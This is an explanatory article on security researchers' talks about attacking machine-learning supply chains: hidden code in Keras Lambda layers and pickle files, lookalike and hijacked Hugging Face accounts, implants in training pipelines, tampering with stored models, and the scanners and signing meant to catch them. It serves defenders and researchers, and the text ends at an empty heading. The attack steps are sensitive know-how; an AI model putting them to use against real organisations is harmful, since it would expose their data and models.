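# Adrian Wood and Mary Walker's conference talks on attacking machine-learning supply chains and MLOps platforms

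## What Wood and Walker presented, from August 2023 to August 2024

Adrian Wood and Mary Walker are security engineers who, while working at the file-storage company Dropbox, gave conference talks on how to attack companies through the machine-learning models they download. These models are part of the machine-learning supply chain, which is the outside models, data and software that an organisation uses to build its own models. Wood and Walker showed that a model from a public website can carry hidden code, which tends to run right beside a company's most sensitive data. Wood presented the attack alone in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. He and Walker presented it together, with her work on detection, at CactusCon 12 in Arizona in February 2024 and at Black Hat Asia in Singapore that April.

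Wood worked on Dropbox's red team, which tested the company's defences by attacking it with permission. In ITSPmagazine's *Confused Learning*, a podcast interview from a couple of weeks before the Black Hat talk, he said he started around 2008 as an independent consultant testing web applications. The work grew into a company, which he ran for about eight years. He then sold parts of it, moved to the United States and worked for a large bank, first in security research and later on its red team, before joining Dropbox around 2022. According to the biographies beside Wood and Walker's CactusCon abstract, *A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon* (2024), he also founded the bank's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In October 2023 he published the Offensive ML Playbook (2023), a public collection of attacks that use or target machine learning. He favoured attacks that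 come with usable code, and had tried most of them himself.

Walker worked on Dropbox's threat intelligence team, which studies attackers and their methods. She too had started on a red team, but soon moved to malware analysis and digital forensics, which involves working out what an intruder did from the traces left on a machine. At Amazon she had built tools for security teams and automated forensic work in the company's cloud. She told ITSPmagazine that she knew nothing about machine learning when the project began. Dropbox let her do research, and she used that opportunity to examine Wood's attacks as an investigator would after a break-in.

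### From a model hub into a company

Training a capable model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, so engineers often start from a model that somebody else has trained. They find it on a model hub, a public site where people upload and download trained models; Hugging Face is the best known. For example, an engineer might need software that picks out the names of people and companies in a text. They search the hub for that task, skim the model card (the page where the uploader describes the model) and copy the model's name into their code. When the code runs, a software library downloads the model's files from the hub and loads them.

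Almost anyone can upload a model, and a model's popularity is a poor guide to its origin. Walker said in Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024), a news preview of the Black Hat talk, that a model from an unknown person will often shoot up Hugging Face's trending list. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, known vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, but Dark Reading still compared its position with that of npm and PyPI, the public sites for JavaScript and Python packages, where attackers have planted malicious code for years. Companies have had time to adapt to those attacks, and Wood told ITSPmagazine that most had learned to have developers fetch packages from an internal store instead of the public sites. Models had no such history, and Walker's impression was that many organisations did not yet see them as a possible source of malware.

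Once inside the company, the model enters a pipeline, an automated series of steps that turns data into a working model. The software company JFrog described the usual order in slides for Black Hat USA 2024. The pipeline takes in data, cleans and prepares it, trains a model on it and deploys the result. A pre-trained model from outside enters at the start. The company adopting it adjusts it using in-house data, stores the new version and passes it to the servers that answer users' requests.

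An MLOps (machine-learning operations) platform, such as MLflow or Amazon SageMaker, is the software that runs the training, tracking, storage and deployment of models. To show why tracking matters, Wood gave the example of a company with a European customer who asks it to delete their information. The company then has to retrain, without that customer's data, any models that were trained on it, so it needs a record of what went into each model.

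The model registry is the part of the platform that stores approved models and their versions. Other systems take their models from it, so anyone who can write to it can change what the company runs. Write access is fairly easy to get from inside the pipeline, because training jobs have to save their finished models. Wood told ITSPmagazine that he had this access once his code was running in a pipeline, and that he used it to change a fact in a stored language model.

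The data first drew Wood to these systems. In *You sound … confused, anyways*, the slides for his DEF CON talk, he argued that machine-learning engineers have to work with restricted data, usually in the company's highest sensitivity class. An intruder who gets in through a model may start close to that data, without the moves from machine to machine that are normally needed after getting in through an employee's laptop. The intruder is also harder to detect, because training jobs routinely read large amounts of sensitive data. Walker added that these environments tend to be "scrappy", because their teams are under pressure to move fast, and that a single model may have a path into several of the company's data stores.

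These are practitioners' generalisations, and neither speaker put a figure on how many companies fit them. Other specialists share the concern about training systems. *Becoming the Trainer*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the TROOPERS conference, describes training as the most critical phase in a model's life, because an intruder there could steal, tamper with or disable the models under development. Engineers who at least skim a model card are also becoming less typical. Ali and Case warned in *The Model Is the Malware*, a poster for DEF CON 34 in 2026, that automated pipelines and AI agents may now choose, adjust and deploy a model from a hub before anyone has looked at it.

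### Why a model file can be a program

Wood had been running models since 2018 but, by his own account, understood only much later that they were programs. A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. To use them, a computer also needs instructions for how to arrange them into layers and what to calculate at each layer. Somebody has to package the weights and instructions so that they load on another person's machine, and Wood told ITSPmagazine that this packaging turns the numbers into a program.

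This step, called serialization, saves a program's objects to a file so that another program can rebuild them later. Some formats hold only data. Safetensors, which Hugging Face offers as a safer option, stores the arrays of numbers and leaves the loading software to determine how to use them. Pickle, Python's own format and a common one for models, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction may tell Python to call a function. The loader follows these instructions in order, so if whoever made the file has added a call unrelated to the model, the loader makes that call too, before the engineer has given the model any input.

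Attackers can also exploit Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Its Lambda layer holds arbitrary Python code that runs when the model is used. Walker noted that this is a legitimate feature, since engineers sometimes need a small piece of arithmetic in the middle of a model. Wood chose it for his demonstrations. Changing the file format alone would not remove the wider problem, because code can be stored in the saved objects or in the model's own design.

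Wood said both on his slides and to Dark Reading that models are not pure functions, the programming term for calculations that turn an input into an output and have no other effect. A model can give the correct answer and, in the same run, do something else on the machine. Testing a downloaded model for accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it is safe.

Specialists already knew a good part of this. Wood remarked that speakers had been warning Black Hat audiences about pickle for more than 15 years. *Malice in Chains*, an abstract by other researchers for CanSecWest 2024, argued that models are essentially code, yet companies do not routinely check them for tampering, sign them cryptographically or even scan them for malware. Wood's contribution was to show how an attacker could get a malicious model file into a particular company, and what the attacker would find there.

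### The three talks

Wood gave the first talk in August 2023 at the AI Village, one of the themed areas within DEF CON that run their own programmes. Its full title was "You sound … confused, anyways - thanks for the jewels", the jewels being a company's most valuable data. The talk was new in covering the complete route from choosing a target to taking its data, using Hugging Face accounts that looked like those of well-known companies and Keras models that ran hidden code while still giving correct results. He addressed it to other red teams, and much of it was practical advice, such as how to keep the hidden code from running on bystanders' machines and what to look for once inside. On one slide he noted that he knew of no case where anyone had detected the technique in real use. That could mean that nobody was using it or that nobody was looking for it, and the slides don't show which.

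Wood told ITSPmagazine that the rush to build AI products had attracted him because people hurrying to get to market or to spend investors' money are less likely to notice what somebody slips past them.

Walker joined Wood on stage for an hour at CactusCon 12 on 17 February 2024. She presented the new material, which covered ways to detect malicious models, a system for examining thousands of models at a time, and documentation of how the files are built, so that forensic investigators would know where to look. They promised to release all of it as open-source code. Their boldest claim, made in the talk's abstract, was that Wood had used new techniques to compromise some of the largest companies in the world, and had discovered one of those techniques by accident. The abstract doesn't name the companies, so outside readers have only the speakers' word for the scale. The mechanism is easier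 to accept, because it depends on documented features of the file formats and on a hub that let Wood register other companies' names.

The third talk, "Confused Learning: Supply Chain Attacks through Machine Learning Models", was given at Black Hat Asia on 18 April 2024. Black Hat later put a recording on YouTube. Judging by the summary in Class Central's *Confused Learning*, an online course catalogue entry, the speakers kept the attack and the forensic work and added advice on hunting for malicious models already in circulation. Walker also released her detection tool at the talk. She had withheld its name in the podcast, but the Offensive ML Playbook now lists it as bhakti and links to the Black Hat talk.

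By then the intended audience had widened. Walker told ITSPmagazine that she hoped incident responders would attend, and that listeners needed no background in machine learning. Wood also wanted managers and people in governance there, partly because a new international standard for AI was about to make the origin of models their concern. He wanted to correct a belief that only the most sophisticated attackers could manage such an operation. He thought anyone who could run a command-and-control system, the ordinary software hackers use to direct machines they have broken into, could do it. His own experience lends that some support, though he had worked in security for about 15 years and had been running models for about five.

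### No record of a talk at DEF CON 32

No abstract, slides or recording supports the claim that Wood and Walker also gave a joint talk at DEF CON 32 in August 2024. AI Village's (2024) schedule for the convention contains no title resembling their work. *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, a catalogue of speakers' names and abstracts from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, lists neither of them among the main-track, AI Village or AppSec Village talks. TheTVDB's unofficial list of recordings, *DEF CON*, has no matching entry either.

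Wood's biography supports the same conclusion. UNC Charlotte's *Adrian Wood*, a speaker page for a cybersecurity symposium that was online by October 2024, lists DEF CON 30 and 31, the AI Village and Black Hat Asia among his past appearances. It doesn't mention DEF CON 32, held two months earlier, though the list ends with "many others" and so isn't meant to be complete. A small session in the Cloud Village or the Red Team Village could still be missing from all of these lists. DEF CON's *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (2024) was a main-stage talk on planting backdoors in machine-learning pipelines, but the speaker was Suha Sabi Hussain of the security firm Trail of Bits.

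## August 2023: false company accounts and models that run hidden code

A malicious model on a model hub does no harm until somebody at the target company downloads and runs it. Wood's blog, 5stars217, has a long account of how he got people to do this, written to accompany his DEF CON talk. He exploited names on Hugging Face in several ways. In organisation confusion, employees join an account that looks like their employer's but belongs to someone else. In model confusion, an attacker publishes a model under a name that a private project uses, so the project fetches the wrong one. In typosquatting, an attacker chooses a name that is easy to mistake for a trusted one. Wood tried all of these at roughly the same time, against many companies.

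### Organisation confusion

An organisation on Hugging Face is a shared account whose members work on the same models. In 2023 any user could create one under any name not already taken, whatever their email address, and many well-known companies had not claimed theirs. Wood registered several of these companies' names. He told ITSPmagazine that one was Dropbox, his own employer, and that others belonged to companies with bug-bounty programmes. At first he only wanted a famous name to lend his models credibility, but then engineers from those companies started asking to join.

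Suppose Wood has registered a large company's name as an organisation on Hugging Face. One of the company's engineers finds the organisation, assumes it belongs to the employer and asks to join. As administrator, Wood approves the request and gives the engineer permission to upload. The engineer uploads a model that the company uses, perhaps marking it private. Even if the model is private, Wood can use his administrator access to add hidden code to it and save it under the same name. The next time the company's pipeline downloads the model, it loads the altered version, and Wood's code runs inside the company, close to the data that the pipeline handles.

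The attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to try an unfamiliar model, because the company already trusts this one. In 5stars217's *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a later post on the same blog, Wood called organisation confusion the most effective way he had found to get malicious models in front of people. He could also invite employees himself, and the invitations looked official because Hugging Face sent them from its own address. Wood wanted them to come from the inviter's address instead, and suggested requiring anyone who creates a company's organisation to have an email address at that company.

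### What the "verified" mark prevented

Hugging Face already had an optional email check. An administrator could enter the company's email domain in the organisation's settings. Employees with a matching address could then join with one click, and the organisation's page showed a "verified" mark. According to wording quoted in *Access control for organization with verified name*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, one of the administrator's own addresses had to match the domain. An outsider without a company address therefore couldn't get the mark.

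The outsider could still register the name, admit employees and alter their models. For most of the time he was doing this, Wood didn't know the verification badge existed, and in his experience it made no difference to how people behaved. *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, a report from Protect AI, a security company that scans models, suggests why. Visitors easily overlook a missing badge, and a program that fetches a model by name cannot check whether the organisation is verified.

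The arrangement has changed little since. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Advanced Security*, as it stood online in April 2026, the badge depends on a membership setting available only on paid plans. A genuine organisation may therefore also lack the badge, so a missing badge is only weak evidence that an account is false.

An organisation that finds its name taken on Hugging Face can ask the company for it. In May 2025, developers at Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, noticed that somebody held the name "debian" there. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) told colleagues that he had contacted Hugging Face and set up a temporary organisation under another name while he worked through the steps for claiming the original. He couldn't join the existing one with his Debian address, and concluded that its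 holder had never linked it to the project's domain. Wood advised companies to check who owns their name before an attacker registers it, as many already do with web addresses.

### How good the evidence is

Wood is the only source for most of this. He names no company except Dropbox and doesn't say how many names he registered, how many engineers joined or how often his code ran. Since he used several methods at once, his ranking of them is an impression. He reported earning a number of bug bounties with the technique, which would mean that some companies accepted his findings, but the details were still awaiting disclosure. If, as he wrote, an investigator at one target noticed an early version of his malware and took it for normal training activity, then at least one company's pipeline ran it.

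While scanning more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face, Protect AI found accounts that used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other companies but did not belong to them. Several hosted malicious code. An account in the name of the retail group Alshaya offered an image-recognition model that copied the user's environment variables (settings that often include passwords for other services) to an outside server.

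This confirms that the method was available, but it's weaker evidence that criminals were using it. Wood wrote in March 2024 that some of his own code had appeared in recent articles about malicious models, and he suspected that bounty hunters and red teams had uploaded many of the other models.

### Model confusion and abandoned names

Wood's blog post mentions model confusion in only one line and doesn't describe a case of it. He compared it to dependency confusion, an attack in which a company's software installs a public package because it has the same name as a private one.

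*AI Model Confusion*, a later report from another security company, Checkmarx, showed how this works with models. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name separated by a slash. The path to a model on the user's own computer can look the same, and Hugging Face's software accepts either. For example, a program may load a model from a local folder called "checkpoints". If a colleague copies the program without that folder, the software looks for an account called "checkpoints" on Hugging Face instead.

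That account name was free until Checkmarx registered it to keep attackers away. Checkmarx had found the name in sample code from a Fortune 500 firm, and "outputs", another common folder name, in code from a Fortune 100 firm. The Fortune 500 firm's sample also allowed code supplied with a model to run, so whoever owned the account could have taken over the user's machine. Without that permission, the user would still have received a stranger's model. Checkmarx reported the problem to Hugging Face in October 2025. Other users already held some of the risky names, but Checkmarx found no malicious activity. Developers can prevent the mistake by setting the software to load only local files. Checkmarx presented both the attack and its name as new, though Wood had used the attack's name two years earlier.

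An account name can also pass to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, studied this problem on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse*. When an organisation deletes its account, the name becomes available again, and whoever registers it can upload a model under the old model's name. Every program that still refers to that name will then fetch the new model.

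Programs stop working between the deletion and the takeover, which may warn users. Users get no such warning if the original owner first transferred the model to another organisation, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and somebody else registers its name, the redirection breaks and programs receive the new holder's model.

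Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted account names, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained remote access to the system that ran it. On Vertex AI they reached a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's environment, which gave them initial access to the customer's account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names an attacker could register. Their evidence is firmer than Wood's because they named the services and showed the result on each, although they recorded no attack by criminals.

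After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing authors and blocking their deployment. In September the researchers wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They advised companies to request one exact version of a model or keep a checked copy in their own storage. Either measure would also have protected the company in the example above, if it had chosen its version before Wood altered the model.

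### Correct answers from a model with hidden code

A malicious model is only useful to an attacker if nobody removes it from the pipeline, so Wood wanted his models to work properly. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which receives numbers, does a calculation and passes the results on. Wood added a Keras Lambda layer whose Python function started a hidden program on the machine and passed the numbers on unchanged, so the extra layer didn't affect the model's answers.

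The code ran both when a company trained the model and when it used the model to make predictions. It was hard to spot among the model's files because Keras stores the function in compiled form rather than as readable text. The security company HiddenLayer also described Lambda layers as an easy way to put code into a Keras model.

Loading either a pickle file or a Keras model can be dangerous. Code hidden in a pickle file runs as Python unpacks the file. A Keras Lambda layer's code is part of the model's calculation, but Walker told ITSPmagazine that it runs as a model is loaded and trained.

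### Keras's safe mode

On 16 April 2024, two days before the Black Hat Asia talk, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published an advisory about Lambda layers, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). It told users to move to Keras 2.13 or later, where a "safe mode" blocks models that contain Lambda layers by default. But safe mode checked only the newest of Keras's file formats, and Wood had used an older one, so it would not have stopped his demonstration.

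Google, which develops TensorFlow, the software these models run on, did not accept that this was a vulnerability. TensorFlow's documentation already included a warning that models are practically programs, and that using an untrusted one amounts to running untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center gave the problem an official number anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade. It argued that many newcomers to machine learning don't know about the warning and assume that a model only calculates predictions. Wood's targets seem to have made the same assumption, which is a good reason to build the protection into the software.

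Safe mode has since proved hard to get right. In March 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a way around it in the newest format. An attacker could edit the file that describes a model's structure to make Keras call other Python functions during loading. Keras's developers fixed this, but by August attackers could bypass the fix by misusing functions built into Keras, according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Another OSV entry, *PYSEC-2025-123*, reports that Keras 3 versions before 3.11.3 ignored safe mode when loading Lambda layers from files in an older format, although the CERT Coordination Center had already pointed out the same gap in Keras 2.

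OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026), from July, describes another flaw, in a different kind of layer that could load a second model supplied by the attacker. That model's code ran during predictions even with safe mode on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026), from August, concerns the Lambda layer again. Some Keras functions treated safe mode as deliberately switched off when it had not been set, and so allowed the layer's code to run. Versions 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 fix that error.

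These notices describe what an attacker could do and don't report actual attacks. A company that keeps Keras up to date has the fixes for the known flaws. But Keras still allows models to carry code, so its developers have to block every way a stranger's code could run.

### What Safetensors leaves out

Safetensors files contain no code, so they have no equivalent of a poisoned pickle or a Lambda layer. Wood called the format "awesome" and considered ONNX, another format for exchanging models, more resistant than most. In 2023, however, he expected his approach to keep working because companies supported all the major formats and engineers would ask for exceptions if anyone tried to ban the risky ones.

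Along with the weights, a model download usually includes a configuration file that tells the software how to build the model. Pluto Security found that changing one entry in this file could make Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, run an attacker's code even when the user had forbidden code supplied with models. Storing the weights safely would not have prevented this. The flaw was present in versions released from August 2025 and affected only machines with a certain additional package installed. A new version fixed it in March 2026.

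### Lookalike names and the false OpenAI release

Wood thought lookalike names would work well on Hugging Face. Its typeface made the number 1 and a lowercase L hard to tell apart, and new developers appeared so often that an unfamiliar account attracted little suspicion. On his DEF CON slides, he added that a model's download and like counts were easy to inflate. He later suggested that Hugging Face compare new names with popular ones and flag those that differ by only a few letters.

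In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In May an attacker using the account Open-OSS uploaded a repository also called "privacy-filter", with a description copied almost word for word from the original. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that it reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These counts were almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names fitting two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people were affected, and HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of victims.

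Hugging Face removed the project after HiddenLayer reported it. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* from that month, the platform's content policy already banned malicious code and offering rewards for likes.

The attacker had changed one part of the copied description to tell users to download the project and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six other projects, uploaded two weeks earlier under a different account. This attack was simpler than Wood's because users ran the script themselves, so the attacker didn't need to hide code in a model, and a safer format for the weights would not have prevented it.

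## Early 2024: finding malicious models and advising defenders

Security staff at one of Wood's targets detected an early version of his implant, the hidden program that gave him remote control of a machine, while it was running in the company's machine-learning pipeline. 5stars217 quotes the investigator's view that "this behavior may be expected due to machine learning training". The investigator asked the team to confirm that the user was training a model, and nobody pursued the alert further.

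The user probably was training a model, so an honest answer would not have settled the question. Wood pointed out that checking the implant itself would have exposed him. VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs, would have identified it as Sliver, a known remote-control tool.

### Why antivirus programs missed the model

The model that delivered the implant was harder to recognise. Wood couldn't upload his whole model folder to VirusTotal, so he uploaded only the file that held his compiled function. He published the poor result as a warning against relying on existing automated tools. Antivirus programs mostly look for signs of known malware, and the file didn't contain the recognisable malware because the function fetched it when the model ran.

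Anyone who knew where to look could find the code quickly. Wood extracted the function, listed the operations it called and thought the warning signs were obvious. But he had already argued in 5stars217's *On Malicious Models* (2023) that a business probably couldn't inspect every model it wanted to try this way. He later suggested examining only the files that can contain hidden code, which would avoid the need to download entire models.

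### Walker's detection tool

Walker's tool, Dropbox's *Bhakti*, automated the search for malicious models. It came out of a hunt that the company's threat intelligence team carried out on Hugging Face in 2023 and 2024. A monitoring system in Amazon's cloud checks Hugging Face for new models and queues them for analysis. A server takes each model from the queue and looks for a Lambda layer in the files where Keras describes the model's structure. If it finds one, it tries to extract the layer's code so that an analyst can read it.

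The tool also includes three detection rules. One matches any Keras model with a Lambda layer. Another matches a layer that uses a common library for sending web requests, and the last matches a layer that uses Python's library for starting other programs. Using these libraries doesn't prove bad intent, but a layer meant for simple arithmetic rarely needs them. The rules cover only these two libraries, and the tool ignores pickle files.

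Neither speaker published figures for how well the tool worked. Wood and Walker wrote about analysing "thousands" of models, and Wood told ITSPmagazine that they had excellent data on the tool's results. The repository doesn't give the number of models examined or the number found to be malicious, so outsiders can't use it to judge the tool's accuracy.

Walker hoped other people would improve the code and write more rules. By June 2025, only 14 people had bookmarked Dropbox's *Bhakti* (2024) on GitHub, and nobody had made a public copy to work on. Its last update was three days before the Black Hat talk.

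### The Offensive ML Playbook

Wood's other public resource was the Offensive ML Playbook, which he published on 26 October 2023 to help red teams (authorized attackers) choose an attack quickly. He released version 2.0.0 exactly a year later. The playbook covers the use of machine learning in ordinary hacking, attacks on models themselves and attacks through the supply chain. A newer defensive category includes Walker's tool. Some pages are polished, while others are a few notes Wood took at conferences.

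Almost all the entries on attacking models and supply chains have an identifier from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A security team can use it to look up the technique in ATLAS or to sort the entries automatically.

Wood chose attacks with usable code because he was writing for people who have to carry them out, not academics. Others in the field are wary of releasing such code. JFrog's early 2024 report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, called it a fundamental principle of security research not to publish working exploits. JFrog was criticising people who had uploaded a harmful model to Hugging Face, and it didn't mention the Playbook. JFrog had itself uploaded a test model that got past the hub's scanner, so its main objection seems to have been to code that could harm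 whoever downloaded it.

The Playbook doesn't expose bystanders in that way, because its readers have to choose to run an attack, but it does make attacks easier for people who don't have permission to run them. Publication also helped defenders, since Dropbox's hunt developed after Wood began writing about malicious Keras models.

### Advice to defenders

The press and podcasts received the work warmly. Dark Reading presented model hubs as the next big target for supply-chain attacks and quoted Wood's advice that companies review how they analyse models and whether they run them in isolation. Threat researchers from Protect AI, which sells model scanning and so had a commercial interest in the subject, interviewed him about the Playbook for The MLSecOps Podcast's episode *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams*. The hosts of the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, who also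 interviewed Wood, thought most organisations were entirely unprepared. Dark Reading and ITSPmagazine relied on the speakers' account of the attacks.

Wood's first piece of advice on ITSPmagazine was to find out where employees get their models, including those they use without the security team's knowledge. He also recommended an AI bill of materials, a record of where a model came from and of the data, experiments and tests behind each version. A security team could use it to spot a new version with a changed digital fingerprint but no recorded experiments or tests.

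Such a check might expose an intruder who simply replaced a stored model. Walker warned that subtler changes would be harder to judge, because engineers sometimes adjust models with the same tools Wood had used to plant a false fact. A log can record a change without showing whether the company wanted it. Wood admitted that AI bills of materials were very new, and that most organisations had not yet mastered the equivalent for ordinary software.

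### Malicious models found in public

JFrog's early 2024 scan of Hugging Face found about 100 models with harmful code. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a newsletter item on the findings, 95 percent used PyTorch, a machine-learning library that commonly saves models as pickle files, and the rest used Keras. Walker's tool would therefore have covered at most 5 percent of these models.

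One of the PyTorch models, from the account baller423, gave a server on a South Korean research network remote control of the user's machine. JFrog suspected that researchers had made it, partly because the page for a nearly identical model told visitors not to download it. The company connected a decoy machine containing false passwords to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. Users reported a related model as dangerous, and JFrog took this to mean that that model had reached real victims.

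Later searches also found few malicious models. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that monitored more than 705,000 models copied from Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more, hidden in damaged pickle files. The hidden code could run before the files failed to load. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours, according to *nullifAI*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of supply-chain attacks. The developers of PickleScan, the hub's pickle scanner, improved it to handle damaged files.

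Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 they scanned there. They classed only two of these as real-world malware. One posed as a language model whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave an outside server control of the user's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

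### False alarms and missed models

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These figures are much larger, but they include models not shown to be malicious. The company flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code does, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless.

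This caution produces many false alarms. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" because of pickle scans and concluded that more than 96 percent were harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, but academic researchers have since found a similar problem. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3 percent of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these models "unsafe", and all were harmless. In a wider test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Scanners often flag a function by its name without checking how it is used, and many image-recognition models legitimately use a function that attackers also use.

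Lambda layers cause the same problem. In 2023 Wood thought they were unusual in public models. If so, finding one would have been a useful warning. JFrog later found more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on Hugging Face, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users had learned to ignore the label. Walker's broadest rule, which matches every Lambda layer, would raise many of the same false alarms.

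Developers use models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, found that 22 percent of 16,977 models flagged by Protect AI were named in open-source projects. The recurring code patterns they found around these models included no checks on where a model came from. Many of the flagged models may be harmless, so the study is better evidence of developers' habits than of how many projects are in danger.

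Hugging Face's "Safe" label can also be wrong. When researchers tested the hub's scanners for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), none supported the Skops model format, but the hub still marked their malicious Skops files "Safe". JFrog found another model labelled "Safe" that downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model.

Ali and Case compared existing scanners with ModelShield, their own system. They used the 41 malicious models from their search and a separate test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

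| Scanner | Found among the 41 | Found among the 84 | False alarms among the 252 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

The first column favours ModelShield, because Ali and Case had used it to find those 41 models. It missed 37 files in the separate test set, but 23 of them ran without doing anything harmful, such as those that only printed a message. Others needed software the test machine lacked. A more worrying result comes from a check of 10,000 models from the hubs, in which ModelShield found only five of the eight malicious ones that Ali and Case could confirm.

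ModelShield runs each model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It links each request to the step in loading or using the model that caused it. The investigator who saw Wood's implant lacked that link, so could not separate the model's behaviour from normal training. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, which Ali and Case consider fast enough to scan a whole hub.

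Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks models without running them. It traces what a pickle file would do, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps make sense as part of rebuilding a neural network. In their tests, it detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones.

VirusTotal (2025), an ordinary antivirus service, also announced in October that it was adding specialised tools such as PickleScan and ModelScan, and that Hugging Face now displayed its results. ModelScan can detect Wood's kind of attack. In a test from the security blog Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, it flagged a Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer, though only as a medium-severity problem.

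### Model signing and company proxies

In 2023, Wood also recommended signing models. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of a file and signs that fingerprint cryptographically. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties signatures to the publisher's login and records them in a public log.

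Signing could have stopped Wood's organisation-confusion attack, because a pipeline that accepted only models signed by the employee who uploaded them would have rejected his altered version. It wouldn't have helped if the employee had signed a model that was already malicious. In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues call signing a first step that provides basic protection against tampering.

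*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, using a common standard. Elsewhere, publishers often sign only the weights, so an attacker can still change the accompanying templates or settings. Signing the complete release would prevent this, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that doing so is rare on open model hubs.

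Companies can also use a proxy, an internal server that fetches outside software for developers, to control what enters. In 2023 Wood wrote that two popular products, JFrog's Artifactory and Sonatype's Nexus, did not protect companies from malicious models the way they did from malicious packages. By early 2024 JFrog was advertising Artifactory, combined with its security software, as a way to block malicious models, and in 2025 it offered a proxy called Curation that, according to the company, stops downloads it considers high-risk. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that at an industry meeting in September 2024 it was still an open question whether Hugging Face was enough or companies should keep their own store of models.

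## From August 2024: attacks on MLOps platforms and movement into company networks

Wood expected his hidden code to run inside a company in either a notebook or a container running a short-lived job. A notebook is a web page where data scientists write code in small blocks and see each block's output underneath. 5stars217 describes both environments as poorly protected. Companies think of them as temporary, so they rarely install the monitoring software that ordinary servers have. Jobs also often run as root, the account with full control of the machine.

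Wood expected to find a password or access key almost at once in the machine's environment variables. Shared notebooks were likely to contain more, such as keys for Snowflake and Spark, which companies use to store and process large amounts of data. He noticed that many companies had built their own tools to connect engineers to training data and stored models. According to 5stars217, these tools usually had access built in or used the logged-in person's access, so an intruder could use them too.

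All this makes lateral movement easy, meaning that an intruder can readily pass from one system to others in the same network. Normally the intruder has to find another machine, then a flaw or a password that opens it. But a training job runs with nobody there to type a password, so the company gives it standing access to the data and the stored models. An intruder who takes over the job gets that access too.

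An intruder with write access to stored models can also alter them. Wood's example was an edit to Llama 2, a Meta language model, to make it name Sydney as the capital of Australia. He told readers who were only hunting for bug bounties to stop before altering a model.

Researchers at JFrog and IBM later examined the platforms themselves, and their findings are easier to check than Wood's because they name the software.

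### Risks that no patch removes

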